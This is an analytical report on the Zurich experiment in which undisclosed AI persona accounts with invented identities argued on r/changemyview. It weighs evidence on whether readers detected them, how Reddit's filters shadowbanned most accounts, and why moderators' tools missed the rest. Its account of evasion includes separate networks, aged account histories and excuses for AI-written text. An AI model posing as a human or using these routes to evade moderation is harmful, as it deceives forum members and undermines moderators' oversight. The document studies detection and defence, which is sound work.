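However, Olejnik also reviews evidence that models can be inconsistent when playing characters. Kovač and colleagues used a 40-item questionnaire to test whether models express the same values across short simulated conversations, and found most of them less stable than people, particularly when they played a variety of characters. The test measured values, so it is weak evidence about whether a model would remember biographical details, such as an invented wife's birthplace. But it does suggest that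 a model can keep the same tone of voice while its character's values change.

An obvious remedy for inconsistency is to show the model what it has already said. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) simulated Reddit threads and gave each AI participant its own previous comments in the thread, under a heading that told it to stay consistent. Some participants also had an age, a gender and a writing style, with sample comments to imitate. Real people wrote the opening of each thread, and the models then added 15 comments. The aim was to see whether AI participants could improve a discussion, not to check them for contradictions.

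That memory covers a single thread, so it would have helped the Zurich accounts very little, because they almost never returned to one. They needed a record of everything each account had claimed across the forum. The average account wrote around 50 comments in total, or roughly 12,000 words, which is short enough to include in the prompt for every new reply. A model with that record could still have made mistakes, but its prompt would have included the account's earlier claims, such as being married.

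## What readers noticed, and what their silence can show

The Zurich researchers' claim that users "never raised concerns" about AI became broader as others repeated it. According to PC Gamer's *Outraged redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, the researchers observed that no member had questioned the comments' origin or "suspected they hadn't been created by humans". The researchers could not have observed that nobody was suspicious, because they could read public replies to their comments but could not know what other readers thought. *Can AI Change Your View?* mentions no survey that might have shown this.

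### From a doubt to a detection

A reader's suspicion about an account leaves no trace unless they voice it in the thread or report the comment privately to the moderators. Even then, someone with the power to act has to believe them.

Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, asked more than 1,000 people to tell bot posts from human ones in discussion threads. The participants did poorly, but the researchers concluded that people can still feel discomfort when they read machine-written text. An original poster who felt that a comment was slightly off might therefore have said nothing, because the doubt was too vague to report.

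People also tolerate accounts they suspect. In *Sword and Shield* (2025), a study of how people use language models when dealing with disinformation, participants suspected that one player's posts came from an AI. They tolerated the posts for several rounds and became strongly suspicious only in the last one. This is a single case, but it fits the results of *Truth Sleuth & Trend Bender* (Logé and Ghori, 2025), which tested a YouTube account whose profile described it as an AI agent. Several users argued back and forth with it about the videos. The only public challenge the paper describes came from a user who replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and then left. If people will debate an account that is labelled as an AI, their willingness to debate an undisclosed one is little evidence of whether they think it is human.

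Private reports are harder to assess. The moderators could search their records for reports against the accounts from before 17 March 2025, but they don't appear to have published a count. The researchers' message shocked them, so no report can have led them to the whole network. A report about one account might still have looked routine. Logan MacGregor, one of the volunteer moderators, has described bots as a daily invasion that the team keeps shutting down.

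### The member who says he recognised a bot

MacGregor is also the best-known reader to have noticed one of the accounts, which he came across as an ordinary member. He told The Washington Post (2025) that he had joined the forum about a year before the story broke, after leaving most other social media because the discussions were so toxic. By 17 March he was, in his words, "a brand new mod".

He described the encounter on Community Signal, a podcast for people who run online communities, a day or two after the researchers apologised. One account had interested him because it was active in some of the same threads. At first he took it for part of a foreign government's misinformation campaign, but its comments didn't fit that explanation. He says he "clearly identified" it as a bot. He wasn't a moderator then, and he did not report it. When the researchers' message arrived, it hurt partly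 because he had seen the behaviour and done nothing.

MacGregor noticed an account that kept turning up, rather than a single suspicious comment. The AI persona accounts almost never posted twice in a thread, so he must have seen this one in several. His first theory, that it was part of a government campaign, may have failed because of the experiment's design. Such a campaign would normally favour one side, whereas these accounts joined randomly assigned threads and argued against whatever the OP believed. But plenty of human members also enjoy arguing against whatever view is posted, and MacGregor doesn't explain what convinced him that this account was a machine.

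His background also makes him a poor guide to what the average member noticed. He has worked in research and emergency management, and he was planning a master's thesis, probably on information campaigns. Someone with those interests is more likely than most to wonder who is behind an account.

MacGregor told this story from memory after he had seen the researchers' list. Once someone knows that an account was fake, they can easily remember a vague unease as a firm conclusion. On the podcast, he doesn't name the account or say when he became suspicious. He didn't report it and doesn't mention telling anyone, so there is no record to check. He also doesn't say how many other accounts he had suspected, and a reader who often suspects bots will sometimes be right. Still, the story is more believable because he told it within months of the events and presents it as his own failure to act. He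 probably did find the account suspicious, but it is less certain that he had settled on the right explanation at the time.

Even if every detail of MacGregor's story is right, it is consistent with the researchers' sentence, because he never raised a concern. It conflicts only with the version in PC Gamer.

No other member with a comparable story has become well known. Others may have made similar claims under the moderators' announcement, but these would have the same weakness, since anyone can say afterwards that they knew. Challenges in the original threads would be better evidence, because their dates would show whether they came before the announcement. Nobody seems to have published a systematic search of the replies there. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed what the accounts wrote, not what people wrote back.

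### Rule 3

The forum's rules also gave members a reason to keep accusations out of the threads. *MoMoE* (2025), a paper on AI tools for moderators, lists Rule 3 as "No bad-faith accusation". A similar rule has existed for years. According to *Before Name-calling* (2018), a study of personal attacks in the forum's debates, moderators deleted comments that accused someone of being unwilling to change their view.

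Neither description mentions AI, so they do not settle whether Rule 3 forbade members to call each other bots. The moderators evidently expected some members to think it did. Near the top of their April 2025 announcement, the CMV Mod Team addressed anyone wondering how to comment on fake AI accounts without breaking the rule. They explained that the comment rules generally don't apply to moderators' posts, and that Rule 3 did not prevent discussion of the accounts named in the announcement. The clarification's heading limited it to "this Post Only". The moderators would hardly have needed to say this if members could make such accusations everywhere, so a member who publicly called flippitjiBBer a bot in February 2025 probably risked having the comment removed.

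Other forums have similar rules. Science Forums, which requires members to label AI-generated content, reminds them that accusing people of being bots or of using AI is off-topic. These rules discourage users who are losing an argument from claiming that their opponent isn't real.

Rule 3 would have encouraged members to report their suspicions privately more than it stopped them from raising suspicions at all. Undisclosed AI content broke Rule 5, and members could report a comment without accusing anyone in public. Reports were the one channel that the researchers could not see.

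It may also have left fewer accusations visible in the surviving threads than readers actually made. If someone accused an account of being a bot and a moderator deleted the comment, a search of the public threads today would miss it. The deleted text may be recoverable, since *Before Name-calling* used a complete copy of the forum, including removed comments, that its researchers had collected in cooperation with Reddit. Someone with the same access could search replies to the AI persona accounts for words such as "bot" or "ChatGPT".

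But the rule cannot easily explain complete silence. People break forum rules all the time, and the 2018 study depended on their doing so. The researchers would probably also have received a notification when someone replied to one of their accounts, even if a moderator later removed the reply. MacGregor, the one member known to have kept a suspicion to himself, said he did so because he wasn't a moderator, and did not mention Rule 3.

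### What zero complaints can rule out

Suppose that the researchers are right and nobody complained in public about any of the 1,532 comments in the archive. If each comment had the same chance p of drawing a complaint, independently of the others, the chance of no complaints at all would be:

(1 − p)^1,532

This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/1,532, or 0.2 percent. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) At any higher rate, the researchers would have had more than a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one complaint. The lack of public complaints therefore suggests a rate below about 0.2 percent, or one in 500 comments.

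The result depends somewhat on the number of comments. The same calculation gives 0.28 percent for the 1,061 posts the researchers had counted when they wrote their sentence, and 0.17 percent for all 1,783 comments in the experiment. Reddit may also have hidden some comments by shadowbanning the accounts that posted them, and readers could not have complained about comments they couldn't see.

A low complaint rate implies a low rate of suspicion only if people usually say what they suspect. Zero complaints are consistent with an expected number of complaints as high as three. So if one in ten comments that arouse suspicion draws a public complaint, up to 30 comments could have aroused suspicion. The table gives the limit for other rates of public complaint.

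| Share of suspicious comments that draw a public complaint | Most comments that could have aroused suspicion | Share of the 1,532 |
|---|---|---|
| One in 2 | 6 | 0.4% |
| One in 10 | 30 | 2% |
| One in 100 | 300 | 20% |
| One in 500 | 1,500 | 98% |

Nobody has measured this share on r/changemyview. Because the subreddit has a rule that discourages accusations and a private way to report, one in 100 is quite plausible. In that case, readers could have suspected a fifth of the comments without anyone saying so publicly. If the share were one in 500, the lack of public accusations would tell us almost nothing about how many comments readers suspected.

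Readers' silence is better evidence about suspicions that many of them shared. If 20 people independently suspect a comment and each has a 1 percent chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent. The limit on such comments is then roughly 1 percent of the archive, or about 16. So it is unlikely that many of the comments seemed obviously machine-written to large numbers of readers, even if many each made a single reader suspicious.

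These limits also assume that the comments were independent trials. This is partly reasonable, since the 1,532 comments appeared on 1,515 threads and nearly every one had a different OP. But only 33 accounts wrote them, and MacGregor's suspicion was about an account. If readers tend to judge accounts, the number of trials is closer to 33, and the upper limit on an account's chance of drawing a complaint rises to about 9 percent. If one suspected account in ten drew a public complaint, as many as 87 percent of the accounts could have aroused suspicion. The right number of trials presumably lies between the two counts, because regulars who read many threads would have judged accounts, while most OPs would have judged a single comment.

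### When experimenters ask people directly

Experiments in which people know they are looking for AI text give a better idea of what readers can recognise. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) reports six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether AI had written various self-descriptions. They were right 50 to 52 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The accuracy figures come from the summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of how book buyers voice suspicion in Amazon reviews.

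*LLM or Human?* (2026) recounts that the participants relied on intuitive but mistaken rules, such as taking personal pronouns as a sign of a human author. That rule would have failed badly against the Zurich accounts, because at least 43 percent of their archived comments contained a first-person identity claim. The invented identities may have reassured readers instead of exposing the accounts.

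Readers of casual online discussions look for other signs. Participants in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) assessed Reddit-style conversations written by language models. They found the conversations too polite, formal and agreeable, and noted a lack of slang, swearing and personal stories. The Zurich accounts told personal stories constantly and disagreed with the OP in 93 percent of comments. The comment about statutory rape contained a "lol", and a reader checking for these signs would have found almost none of them in it.

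More recent experiments have not found that the general public is getting better at recognizing AI text. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 participants, who rated how likely each text was to come from a machine. The average ratings for human and AI texts differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.38). With that many judgments, even a modest average ability to tell them apart would probably have shown up. Texts from small open models with 7 billion parameters were as hard to identify as those from GPT-4o, one of the models that wrote the Zurich comments.

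In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants gave GPT-4o's texts an average score of 0.498, on a scale where 0.5 is the midpoint and lower scores mean more human. They recognised the AI origin of 58.6 percent of fake news items but only 44.6 percent of truthful ones. People seem to base their guess partly on whether a text sounds true, and to treat false texts as more likely to be artificial. If so, an invented anecdote about working in tech would pass easily, because nothing in it sounds false. The two papers deal with similar material and may share some of their data, so they should not count as fully independent evidence.

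Professional knowledge of the subject does not reliably help either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes an experiment by Franke and colleagues in which 45 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists read answers to mental-health questions from newspapers and could not tell AI-written advice from expert advice. Of these experiments, it is the most similar to the case of the account that claimed to be a trauma counsellor, and it suggests that a real counsellor in the thread might not have noticed anything wrong. But 45 people are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference, and the clinicians could not ask the writer questions.

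The same review describes a test in which Fiedler and Döpke gave 63 university lecturers excerpts from academic writing. The lecturers correctly identified 57 percent of the AI texts and 64 percent of the human ones, slightly better than chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes earlier work with GPT-3, a 2020 model, in which training raised people's accuracy only to about 55 percent.

Russell and colleagues (2025), however, found that annotators who use language models daily for writing identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the textual cues that revealed it. *Can Humans Tell?* similarly found that expertise in a text's subject predicted accuracy, even though the participants as a whole could not detect AI-written text.

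This matters more for a forum than for an experiment, because experiments report average results, while one capable reader can be enough to expose an account on a forum. Some of r/changemyview's millions of members certainly used ChatGPT every day. If Russell and colleagues' result carries over to Reddit comments, some members could have recognised at least some of the AI persona accounts' comments. They may never have read those comments, or they may have noticed and kept quiet.

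The result may also apply only partly to the forum. The annotators read non-fiction articles, which give a reader far more evidence than 226 words on a forum. The Zurich comments had also been selected in a tournament and passed a human review. *LLM or Human?* cites work by Köbis and Mossink in which people's success at spotting AI output depended on whether the output had been selected beforehand. An experiment that uses a model's first attempt may therefore give readers an easier task than the forum's members had.

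### Noticing without being asked

Participants in a detection study know that some of the texts come from a machine, so they read each one with that in mind. They have to say whether a machine wrote it, and a wrong answer has no consequences for them. The members of r/changemyview were reading to judge whether an argument was good, on a forum that banned undisclosed AI. At most about one comment in 470 came from the experiment. A member who accused the wrong person would have insulted someone and perhaps broken Rule 3.

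In Fiedler and Döpke's study, lecturers wrongly classified 36 percent of the human texts as AI. If members of r/changemyview had been that suspicious, they would have doubted about 2,500 of the roughly 7,000 comments that the researchers say the forum received each day. People on a forum must need much stronger evidence than the lecturers did before they suspect anyone, so they also miss more AI text.

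Signal detection theory, a standard way of separating how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm, allows a rough estimate. It assumes that every text gives the reader some impression of artificiality, that these impressions follow a bell curve for human texts and another of the same width for AI texts, and that the reader becomes suspicious above some threshold. The distance between the two curves measures the reader's ability. For the lecturers it was:

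d′ = z(0.57) − z(0.36) ≈ 0.53

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A forum reader with the same ability who suspected only 1 percent of human comments would suspect just under 4 percent of AI comments, compared with the lecturers' 57 percent.

If one reader of this kind had read each of the 1,532 archived comments, about 56 would have aroused suspicion. If one suspicion in 100 led to a public complaint, the expected number of complaints would be 0.6, with a 57 percent chance of none. If one in ten did, the expected number would be nearly six, and silence would be very surprising. The estimate takes its measure of ability from academic prose and counts only one reader per comment, so it is only a plausibility check. It suggests that readers' ordinary abilities and ordinary reluctance to accuse strangers could easily explain the silence on r/changemyview, even if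 the accounts had no special skill.

The same reader would suspect about 70 human comments a day and one of the experiment's comments every two days. Nearly all of these suspicions would be wrong, which is a good reason for a rule against voicing them in public.

People are better at spotting AI-generated content when they can pool their doubts. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied r/RealOrAI, a subreddit whose members jointly judge whether a picture, video or recording is real. On 285 posts with a known answer, the group was right 72.3 percent of the time, while someone who always answered "real" would have scored 58 percent. The group's summaries emphasised the most useful evidence. Only 4 percent of individual comments tried to trace an item to its source, but such evidence appeared 4.3 times as often in the summaries. For a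 Reddit comment, the nearest equivalent to tracing the source would be reading the account's other posts and comments on its profile.

r/changemyview had no place for that kind of joint investigation, and Rule 3 would have made it awkward to start one in a thread. But r/RealOrAI also shows the cost. Its members wrongly labelled 55 of the 166 real items as AI, or one in three, and the odds of this mistake grew by about 16 percent a month over the year that Elmas studied. They were also judging images and sound, which can contain visible or audible errors that text lacks.

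Elsewhere on Reddit, people have accused each other, unprompted, of using AI. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) found that accusations came quickly, especially in communities that banned AI images, and suggested that successful posts are more likely to draw them. By that standard, the Zurich accounts should have been obvious targets, because they posted on a forum that banned undisclosed AI and collected far more deltas than most members. This comparison is the best support for the researchers' view that their comments blended in. It is imperfect, because art communities have no known equivalent of Rule 3, and visible errors in an image, such as a hand with six fingers, are easier to point to than signs of AI in a paragraph.

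If someone had called one of the Zurich accounts a bot in the winter of 2024, the accusation would not have proved much, because the moderators would have had to decide whether the accuser had recognised AI writing or was just insulting the comment. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (2026) analysed 25 million comments written between 2023 and 2026 on Reddit and Hacker News, a technology forum. The features that statistically distinguish AI prose from human prose did not predict which human-written comments attracted accusations. People seemed to use "AI slop" as a general insult for writing they found inauthentic. Because this test concerned false accusations, it does not show how often accusers are right when the text does come from a machine. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* raises the same question about Amazon reviewers, whose suspicions could reflect real recognition, mistakes or both.

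## What Reddit's automated filters removed

Reddit hid 21 of the experiment's 34 accounts about four months before the moderators heard of the research. The Zurich researchers gave this figure in their answers to users after the announcement in April 2025. According to 404 Media, they said Reddit's automated spam filters had shadowbanned the accounts. Ho reports that they also said this happened within the first two weeks, leaving 13 accounts in use.

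Reddit has never confirmed the number, but it is probably right. The moderators found 13 accounts still active, which matches the number that would be left, and MacGregor says he listed the closed accounts for a user who asked about them. The researchers also had little reason to exaggerate, since the bans undermine their claim that such accounts blend in seamlessly. It is less certain that automated filters were responsible, though so many bans in two weeks suggest they were. Reddit doesn't explain a shadowban to the account holder, so the researchers could tell that their comments were hidden, but not whether a program or an employee had hidden them.

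### What a shadowban hides

A shadowbanned user can still log in, read threads and post comments, which look normal to them. Other users don't see the comments, and the profile page looks as if the account doesn't exist. But a hidden comment can appear to moderators as removed spam, and they can approve it individually.

The secrecy is meant to waste a spammer's time. Without a ban notice, a spammer may keep posting comments nobody sees for weeks instead of opening another account the same day. This works less well against operators who check, which anyone can do by logging out and looking for their own comments. The Zurich researchers were counting upvotes and deltas, so they had good reason to notice an account that received neither.

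### When the bans happened

MacGregor remembers the timing differently. He told Community Signal that the researchers deployed "31-ish" bots and that Reddit shadowbanned a good number of them before they made it onto the site. Administrata, a website that rewrote 404 Media's report, wrote that Reddit "eventually" shadowbanned the accounts, which suggests a gradual process. 404 Media's report doesn't contain that word and gives no timing, so there is no reason to prefer Administrata's version to the researchers' own answer.

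At least 20 of the 21 banned accounts posted comments. The archive that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed contains comments by 33 accounts, and at most 13 of those had not been banned. MacGregor was therefore wrong about nearly all of the banned accounts if he meant that they never posted, but he may have meant that nobody saw their comments. A shadowbanned account can keep posting, so a comment in the archive may never have been visible. The one account missing from the archive may never have posted, or its comments may have been deleted.

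The researchers ran the accounts, and their version is more precise. It leaves some doubt about whether "the first two weeks" refers to the experiment or to each account. Ho writes that the researchers tried to launch 34 accounts "at first", so the first two weeks of the experiment seems more likely. In that case, the bans came in November or early December 2024, and flippitjiBBer, which posted its abuse story in February, was almost certainly not among the banned accounts.

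Jaidka and Ahmed don't report when each account posted or how much it wrote, so how long the banned accounts lasted is unknown. The surviving accounts averaged about one comment a day. As a rough limit, if the 20 banned accounts in the archive had kept that pace for two weeks, they would have written 280 of its 1,532 comments, leaving about 96 for each survivor. If they had written only one comment each, the survivors would have averaged about 116.

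The overall average of around 50 comments per account therefore describes neither group well. If the surviving accounts made identity claims at the same rate as the whole archive, each had made them in roughly 40 to 50 comments by the end. That is about twice as many as the overall average suggests, and it left many more chances for an account's claims to contradict each other.

### How uncertain the removal rate is

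Reddit removed 21 of 34 accounts, or 62 percent. With so few accounts, chance alone could have moved this figure considerably. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion from a small sample, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 21/34, n is 34, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, which gives a range of 45 to 76 percent.

Even this range is too narrow, because the formula treats the accounts as 34 separate trials. One team ran all of them. If the team created several accounts on the same computer or network, one suspicious sign could have led Reddit to ban the whole group. Survey statisticians deal with this problem by dividing the sample size by a design effect, which for 34 accounts is:

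1 + (34 − 1)ρ

The correlation ρ measures how closely linked the accounts' outcomes were, meaning whether the filters removed each one. It is 0 if the outcomes were independent and 1 if the filters had to remove either all of the accounts or none. The table shows how quickly the uncertainty grows as ρ increases.

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent number of independent accounts | Approximate 95% interval for the removal rate |
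|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 45% to 76% |
| 0.05 | 13 | 36% to 83% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 30% to 86% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 19% to 92% |

Nobody outside Reddit can say which row is right. The mixed outcome rules out a correlation of 1, but not much else. The intervals also apply only to accounts set up the way these were, not to AI persona accounts in general, because the experiment sampled only one operator. Another operator might use older accounts and separate networks and lose hardly any, or make one careless mistake and lose all of them.

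### What the filters may have recognised

Reddit has not published what triggered the bans. Spam filters commonly use an account's age, its network connection, how often it posts and how closely it resembles other accounts. Thirty-four new accounts that all start posting long comments on the same forum could trigger such filters even if a person had written every word. Reddit's lawyer Ben Lee referred to "fake accounts" and "inauthentic content" in a statement quoted by Engadget. Neither term implies that Reddit had recognised the text as machine-written or knew that an account's claim to be a trauma counsellor was false.

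The timing also suggests that the filters weren't mainly reacting to the prose. A filter that recognised the models' writing should have become more likely to catch an account as it posted more. Instead, the bans seem to have stopped just as the surviving accounts were building up their histories. If every two weeks had been as dangerous as the first two, each account would have had about a 38 percent chance of getting through each period. After another seven such periods, the expected number of survivors would have been:

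13 × 0.38⁷ ≈ 0.015

All 13 accounts were still active when the moderators announced the experiment. Perhaps the filters were stricter with new accounts, and these became less likely to be banned as they aged and collected upvotes. The researchers may also have learned from the bans and changed how they posted. Or the 13 may have differed from the banned accounts from the start, for example because the researchers had created them on a different network. These explanations all concern how the accounts looked or behaved rather than how their comments read.

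A removal rate is also weak evidence of a filter's accuracy without a comparison group. Reddit sometimes shadowbans real people by mistake, and newcomers who post long political arguments every day may be especially at risk. Removing 62 percent of the Zurich accounts would be impressive if Reddit hid only 5 percent of such newcomers, but if it hid half of them, the filters barely distinguished the experiment's accounts from genuine ones. Reddit doesn't appear to have published this false-positive rate.

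### Most accounts removed, most comments posted

Reddit caught most of the accounts, but at least 70 percent of the comments probably came from accounts it missed. Under the earlier assumption of one comment a day for two weeks, the banned accounts wrote at most 18 percent of the archived comments. If they also wrote all 251 comments missing from the archive, their share of the whole experiment would be about 30 percent. The 70 percent estimate could be too high if the banned accounts posted much faster than the others.

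The bans may still have reduced the number of comments in the experiment. Thirty-four accounts posting once a day for four months would have written about 4,000 comments, more than twice the actual total. But the researchers may not have planned that many, and human review may have limited their output anyway.

The researchers lost 21 of their 34 accounts, but the remaining 13 were enough to finish the study. At that rate, an operator has to create about 2.6 accounts for each one that survives, which is easy when accounts are free. Removing accounts one at a time is therefore a weak defence against a patient operator. Reddit would have done better to use the banned accounts to find the others, but it either didn't look for connections or didn't find any that led to them.

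The bans also gave the forum's members and moderators no warning of an experiment, since a shadowban comes with no public notice. In *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, University of Melbourne academics Alpert and Adams (2025) ask why Reddit waited for the moderators to complain if it had been able to detect the accounts during the study. Reddit seems not to have waited for the 21 accounts it banned. For the other 13, Alpert and Adams suggest either a flaw in automated detection or "purposeful inaction" by Reddit. A flaw is much more likely, since they offer no evidence that Reddit knew about the 13 and chose to leave them alone, and the company had little to gain from doing so.

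They also write that the moderators had to act to stop the surviving accounts, but the experiment had already ended by then.

### What Reddit has done since

In his statement of 28 April 2025, Lee denied advance knowledge of the experiment and promised to keep strengthening Reddit's detection of inauthentic content, 404 Media reported. He gave no deadline or target.

Reddit has since described several measures. In a June 2026 statement quoted in *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem*, the company said it had recently announced that "any fishy automated accounts" would have to verify their humanity. It also said it gives moderators automated tools that can detect and suspend likely spammers. According to Love, in *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*, the company combines human review with automated systems to find manipulative content.

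Verification might not have stopped the Zurich researchers. Reddit would ask only suspicious-looking accounts to verify, and the 13 that weren't removed apparently did not look suspicious. If the check confirmed only that a human was present, a team member could have passed it for every account, since the researchers say a person posted each comment. A rule that each person may verify only one account would have been much harder to get around, because the team would have needed 34 people. It would also require Reddit to know more about its users, some of whom discuss abuse or illness there because they can use a pseudonym.

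Reddit has also upgraded its automated detection of coordinated fake behaviour, according to TechWyse's *Reddit’s AI Spam Crackdown Turns Forum Seeding Into A Brand Safety Risk*. Reddit says its tools now identify about 25,000 new spammy posts and comments a day, revoke nearly 2 million inauthentic votes and block 23 million spam views. A blocked view is counted each time a real user would have seen the content if Reddit had not intercepted it, according to the advertising news site PPC Land. One popular spam post could therefore account for thousands of blocked views.

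Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, has also acknowledged that automated accounts have become harder to distinguish from people as AI has improved. PPC Land, reporting on his post, said Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day. At that rate, 21 bans over two weeks were unlikely to attract an employee's attention, which makes Lee's statement that Reddit caught many of the accounts without knowing about the experiment more plausible.

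These figures cover only what Reddit caught, so they don't measure what share of AI persona accounts it misses. The Zurich case is unusual because the operators disclosed how many accounts they had started with. Reddit could measure how well its filters work now by having a separate team run test accounts and counting how many are caught, but it doesn't appear to have published such a test.

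## What the volunteer moderators could see

The volunteer moderators of r/changemyview could still have caught the 13 accounts that survived Reddit's filters, but only if something, usually a member's report, drew their attention to one of the accounts' comments. Reported comments join a list called the moderation queue. *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024) explains that only moderators see the report, either in the queue or beside the comment. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) describes two other sources for the queue: Reddit's own spam detection and AutoModerator, a program that flags comments matching patterns that moderators have chosen. Moderators also find problems while reading threads as ordinary members, but no one can read every thread on a large forum.

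### From report to appeal

A moderator then judges the comment against the forum's rules. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) studied this process on r/changemyview in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*. Moderators removed comments for hostility or for failing to challenge the original post, but not for the opinions expressed. They usually replied with the reason and explained how to appeal. A third removal within six months brought a temporary ban. Between January 2015 and March 2018, the moderators removed 22,788 comments by hand, or about 19 a day, often hours after the comments appeared. Some of this may have changed, but the forum still has appeals. MacGregor told Community Signal he was checking the moderators' mail, partly for appeals, when he found the researchers' message.

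One moderator usually decides alone, and another might have decided differently. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which moderators reviewed comments from large discussion forums. Two moderators judging the same comment disagreed 13 percent of the time in one study and 23 percent in the other.

The CMV Mod Team confirmed in its announcement that the AI persona accounts broke Rule 5, which bans undisclosed AI-generated content. This rule is unusually hard to enforce. Moderators can tell that a comment is rude by reading it, but they don't see how it was written.

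The comments gave members few other reasons to report them. A researcher had checked each one for harm, and all but 103 of the 1,532 in the archive disagreed with or corrected the other person. Those 103 might have broken the rule about challenging the post. If the surviving accounts wrote such comments at the same rate as the whole archive, each of them wrote about seven, more than twice the number of removals that used to bring a temporary ban. A moderator could also have removed the comment about statutory rape for agreeing too much with the OP, without doubting that its narrator was real. Reddit's log of moderators' actions in the subreddit would show whether they took any such action.

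Members may also have been unsure what the moderators would do with a report. *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023) found that the forum's users were not very good at predicting moderators' decisions. A member who only vaguely suspected that a commenter was a machine had little reason to expect that a report would help.

### What the queue displays

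What a moderator sees when a report arrives depends partly on which version of Reddit they use. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed 110 moderators, many of whom used more than one. (They stopped recruiting on 26 April 2025 because a controversy over research without consent, evidently this one, had made moderators distrustful of researchers.)

| Version | Moderators using it | What the queue displays | Further context |
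|---|---|---|---|
| Old Reddit | 53 | The comment, its author, its score, the number of reports and the post it belongs to | On other pages |
| New Reddit | 66 | A list that moderators can sort and filter | A click opens the surrounding discussion or the author's activity in the subreddit |
| Mobile app | 72 | A simplified list, with swipes to approve or remove | No panels for the discussion or the author |

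None of these versions shows moderators an account's full history by default. More than 84 percent of the moderators said they at least sometimes left the queue to look for context. Most often they wanted to read the rest of the conversation, but many also checked the author's history to see whether a bad comment was a lapse or part of a pattern of trolling or spam, and so whether to warn the person or ban them. A moderator who opened markusruscht's history with that question in mind would have found months of civil argument and probably closed it. To notice that the details of the narrator's life did not fit together, a moderator would have had to compare them across comments, which moderators rarely have any reason to do.

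Moderators also work quickly. One respondent said they could clear a queue of up to 150 items in under ten minutes, or about four seconds each. Most people need about a minute to read one 226-word comment. Moderators of r/changemyview probably have to read more slowly than that respondent to apply the subreddit's rules, but they still have to divide their time between a reported comment and everything else in the queue.

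The queue may even have helped the accounts. The moderators in the survey used it mainly to review what automated filters had removed, partly to restore legitimate comments. Comments from the 21 shadowbanned accounts could have appeared among the removed spam. A moderator who found a long, polite argument about housing there could reasonably have taken it for a filter's mistake and approved it, though it is unknown whether anyone did.

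### How moderators looked for AI text in 2023

The best evidence of what moderators knew to look for predates the experiment. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2025) reports interviews with 15 Reddit moderators whose communities restricted AI-generated content. The interviews took place in the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Together, the moderators ran more than 100 subreddits. They answered by video, audio call, email or Reddit message, and the median interview lasted about an hour. The researchers then sorted the answers into themes.

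Two of the study's 15 participants moderated r/changemyview. Their main worry was the loss of human connection, though the study lists their level of concern as low. One expected AI to make trolling easier but didn't think the team would be "too stressed handling" it. That was a reasonable prediction about trolls, who want to provoke people, but the Zurich accounts were trying to win arguments politely.

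Lloyd and colleagues describe four general kinds of signs but omit the most specific ones to avoid helping people evade detection. The last column of the table shows how each kind applies to the Zurich accounts.

| Sign | Moderators who mentioned it | What it might have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and form | 12 of 15 | Stock debating phrases, which people also use |
| The user's account and past behaviour | 6 of 15 | Conflicting life stories and changes of style between threads |
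| Departure from the community's usual style | 4 of 15 | Very little in a single comment |
| False or incoherent information | 4 of 15 | Slips such as the Salvadoran family's impossible geography |

False information is a better sign of AI use on some forums than on others. A moderator of r/museum said that a previously unknown 16th-century French painter would immediately look suspicious, because art history has an established canon. Moderators of r/changemyview have no comparable reference for checking a stranger's account of working in a shelter.

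A more promising sign, according to a moderator of r/changemyview, was that suspicious posts were often written very differently from the same user's replies. This works well against an OP who has pasted in a post from ChatGPT, because OPs have to reply to their challengers, and a moderator can notice if those replies are short and clumsy compared with the post. But the Zurich accounts commented on other people's posts, and commenters don't have to reply to anyone. The accounts left about one comment per thread, so a moderator reading a thread would have found no second sample of their writing to compare.

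Other threads contained plenty of comments to compare, possibly written by different models. flippitjiBBer's rambling abuse story might have looked odd beside a brisk comment that began by listing what the OP had overlooked. The moderator described the same comparison, but making it requires opening the profile first.

Account history was the sign most likely to help moderators. Four of those interviewed said that the usual signs of a spam account, such as a recent creation date, also helped them find AI text. But by February 2025, an account that had started in November had three months of steady commenting and perhaps several deltas beside its username, so at a glance it looked like a valued member.

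### Several layers of checks

Most of the 15 moderators had tried automated ways of finding AI text, and six pasted suspicious posts into detection tools by hand, but they didn't consider the tools reliable. One r/changemyview moderator said the team used "several layers" of checks because they didn't necessarily trust a detector's result, and that they always tried to talk to the user. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive, a forum for simple explanations, said they might watch an account for a while before acting, to avoid banning someone who hadn't used AI.

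This caution protects innocent members, but it also gives an operator several chances to escape. A moderator who wrote to one of the Zurich accounts would have reached the researchers, who could have confessed, lied or ignored the message. One r/changemyview moderator told the interviewers that a post was acceptable if it was sufficiently the user's own words, "just sort of juiced up by ChatGPT", so the account could have claimed that its owner had lived through the events and used a chatbot only to improve the writing. Even moderators who correctly recognised AI writing would have had no way to check whether the person was real.

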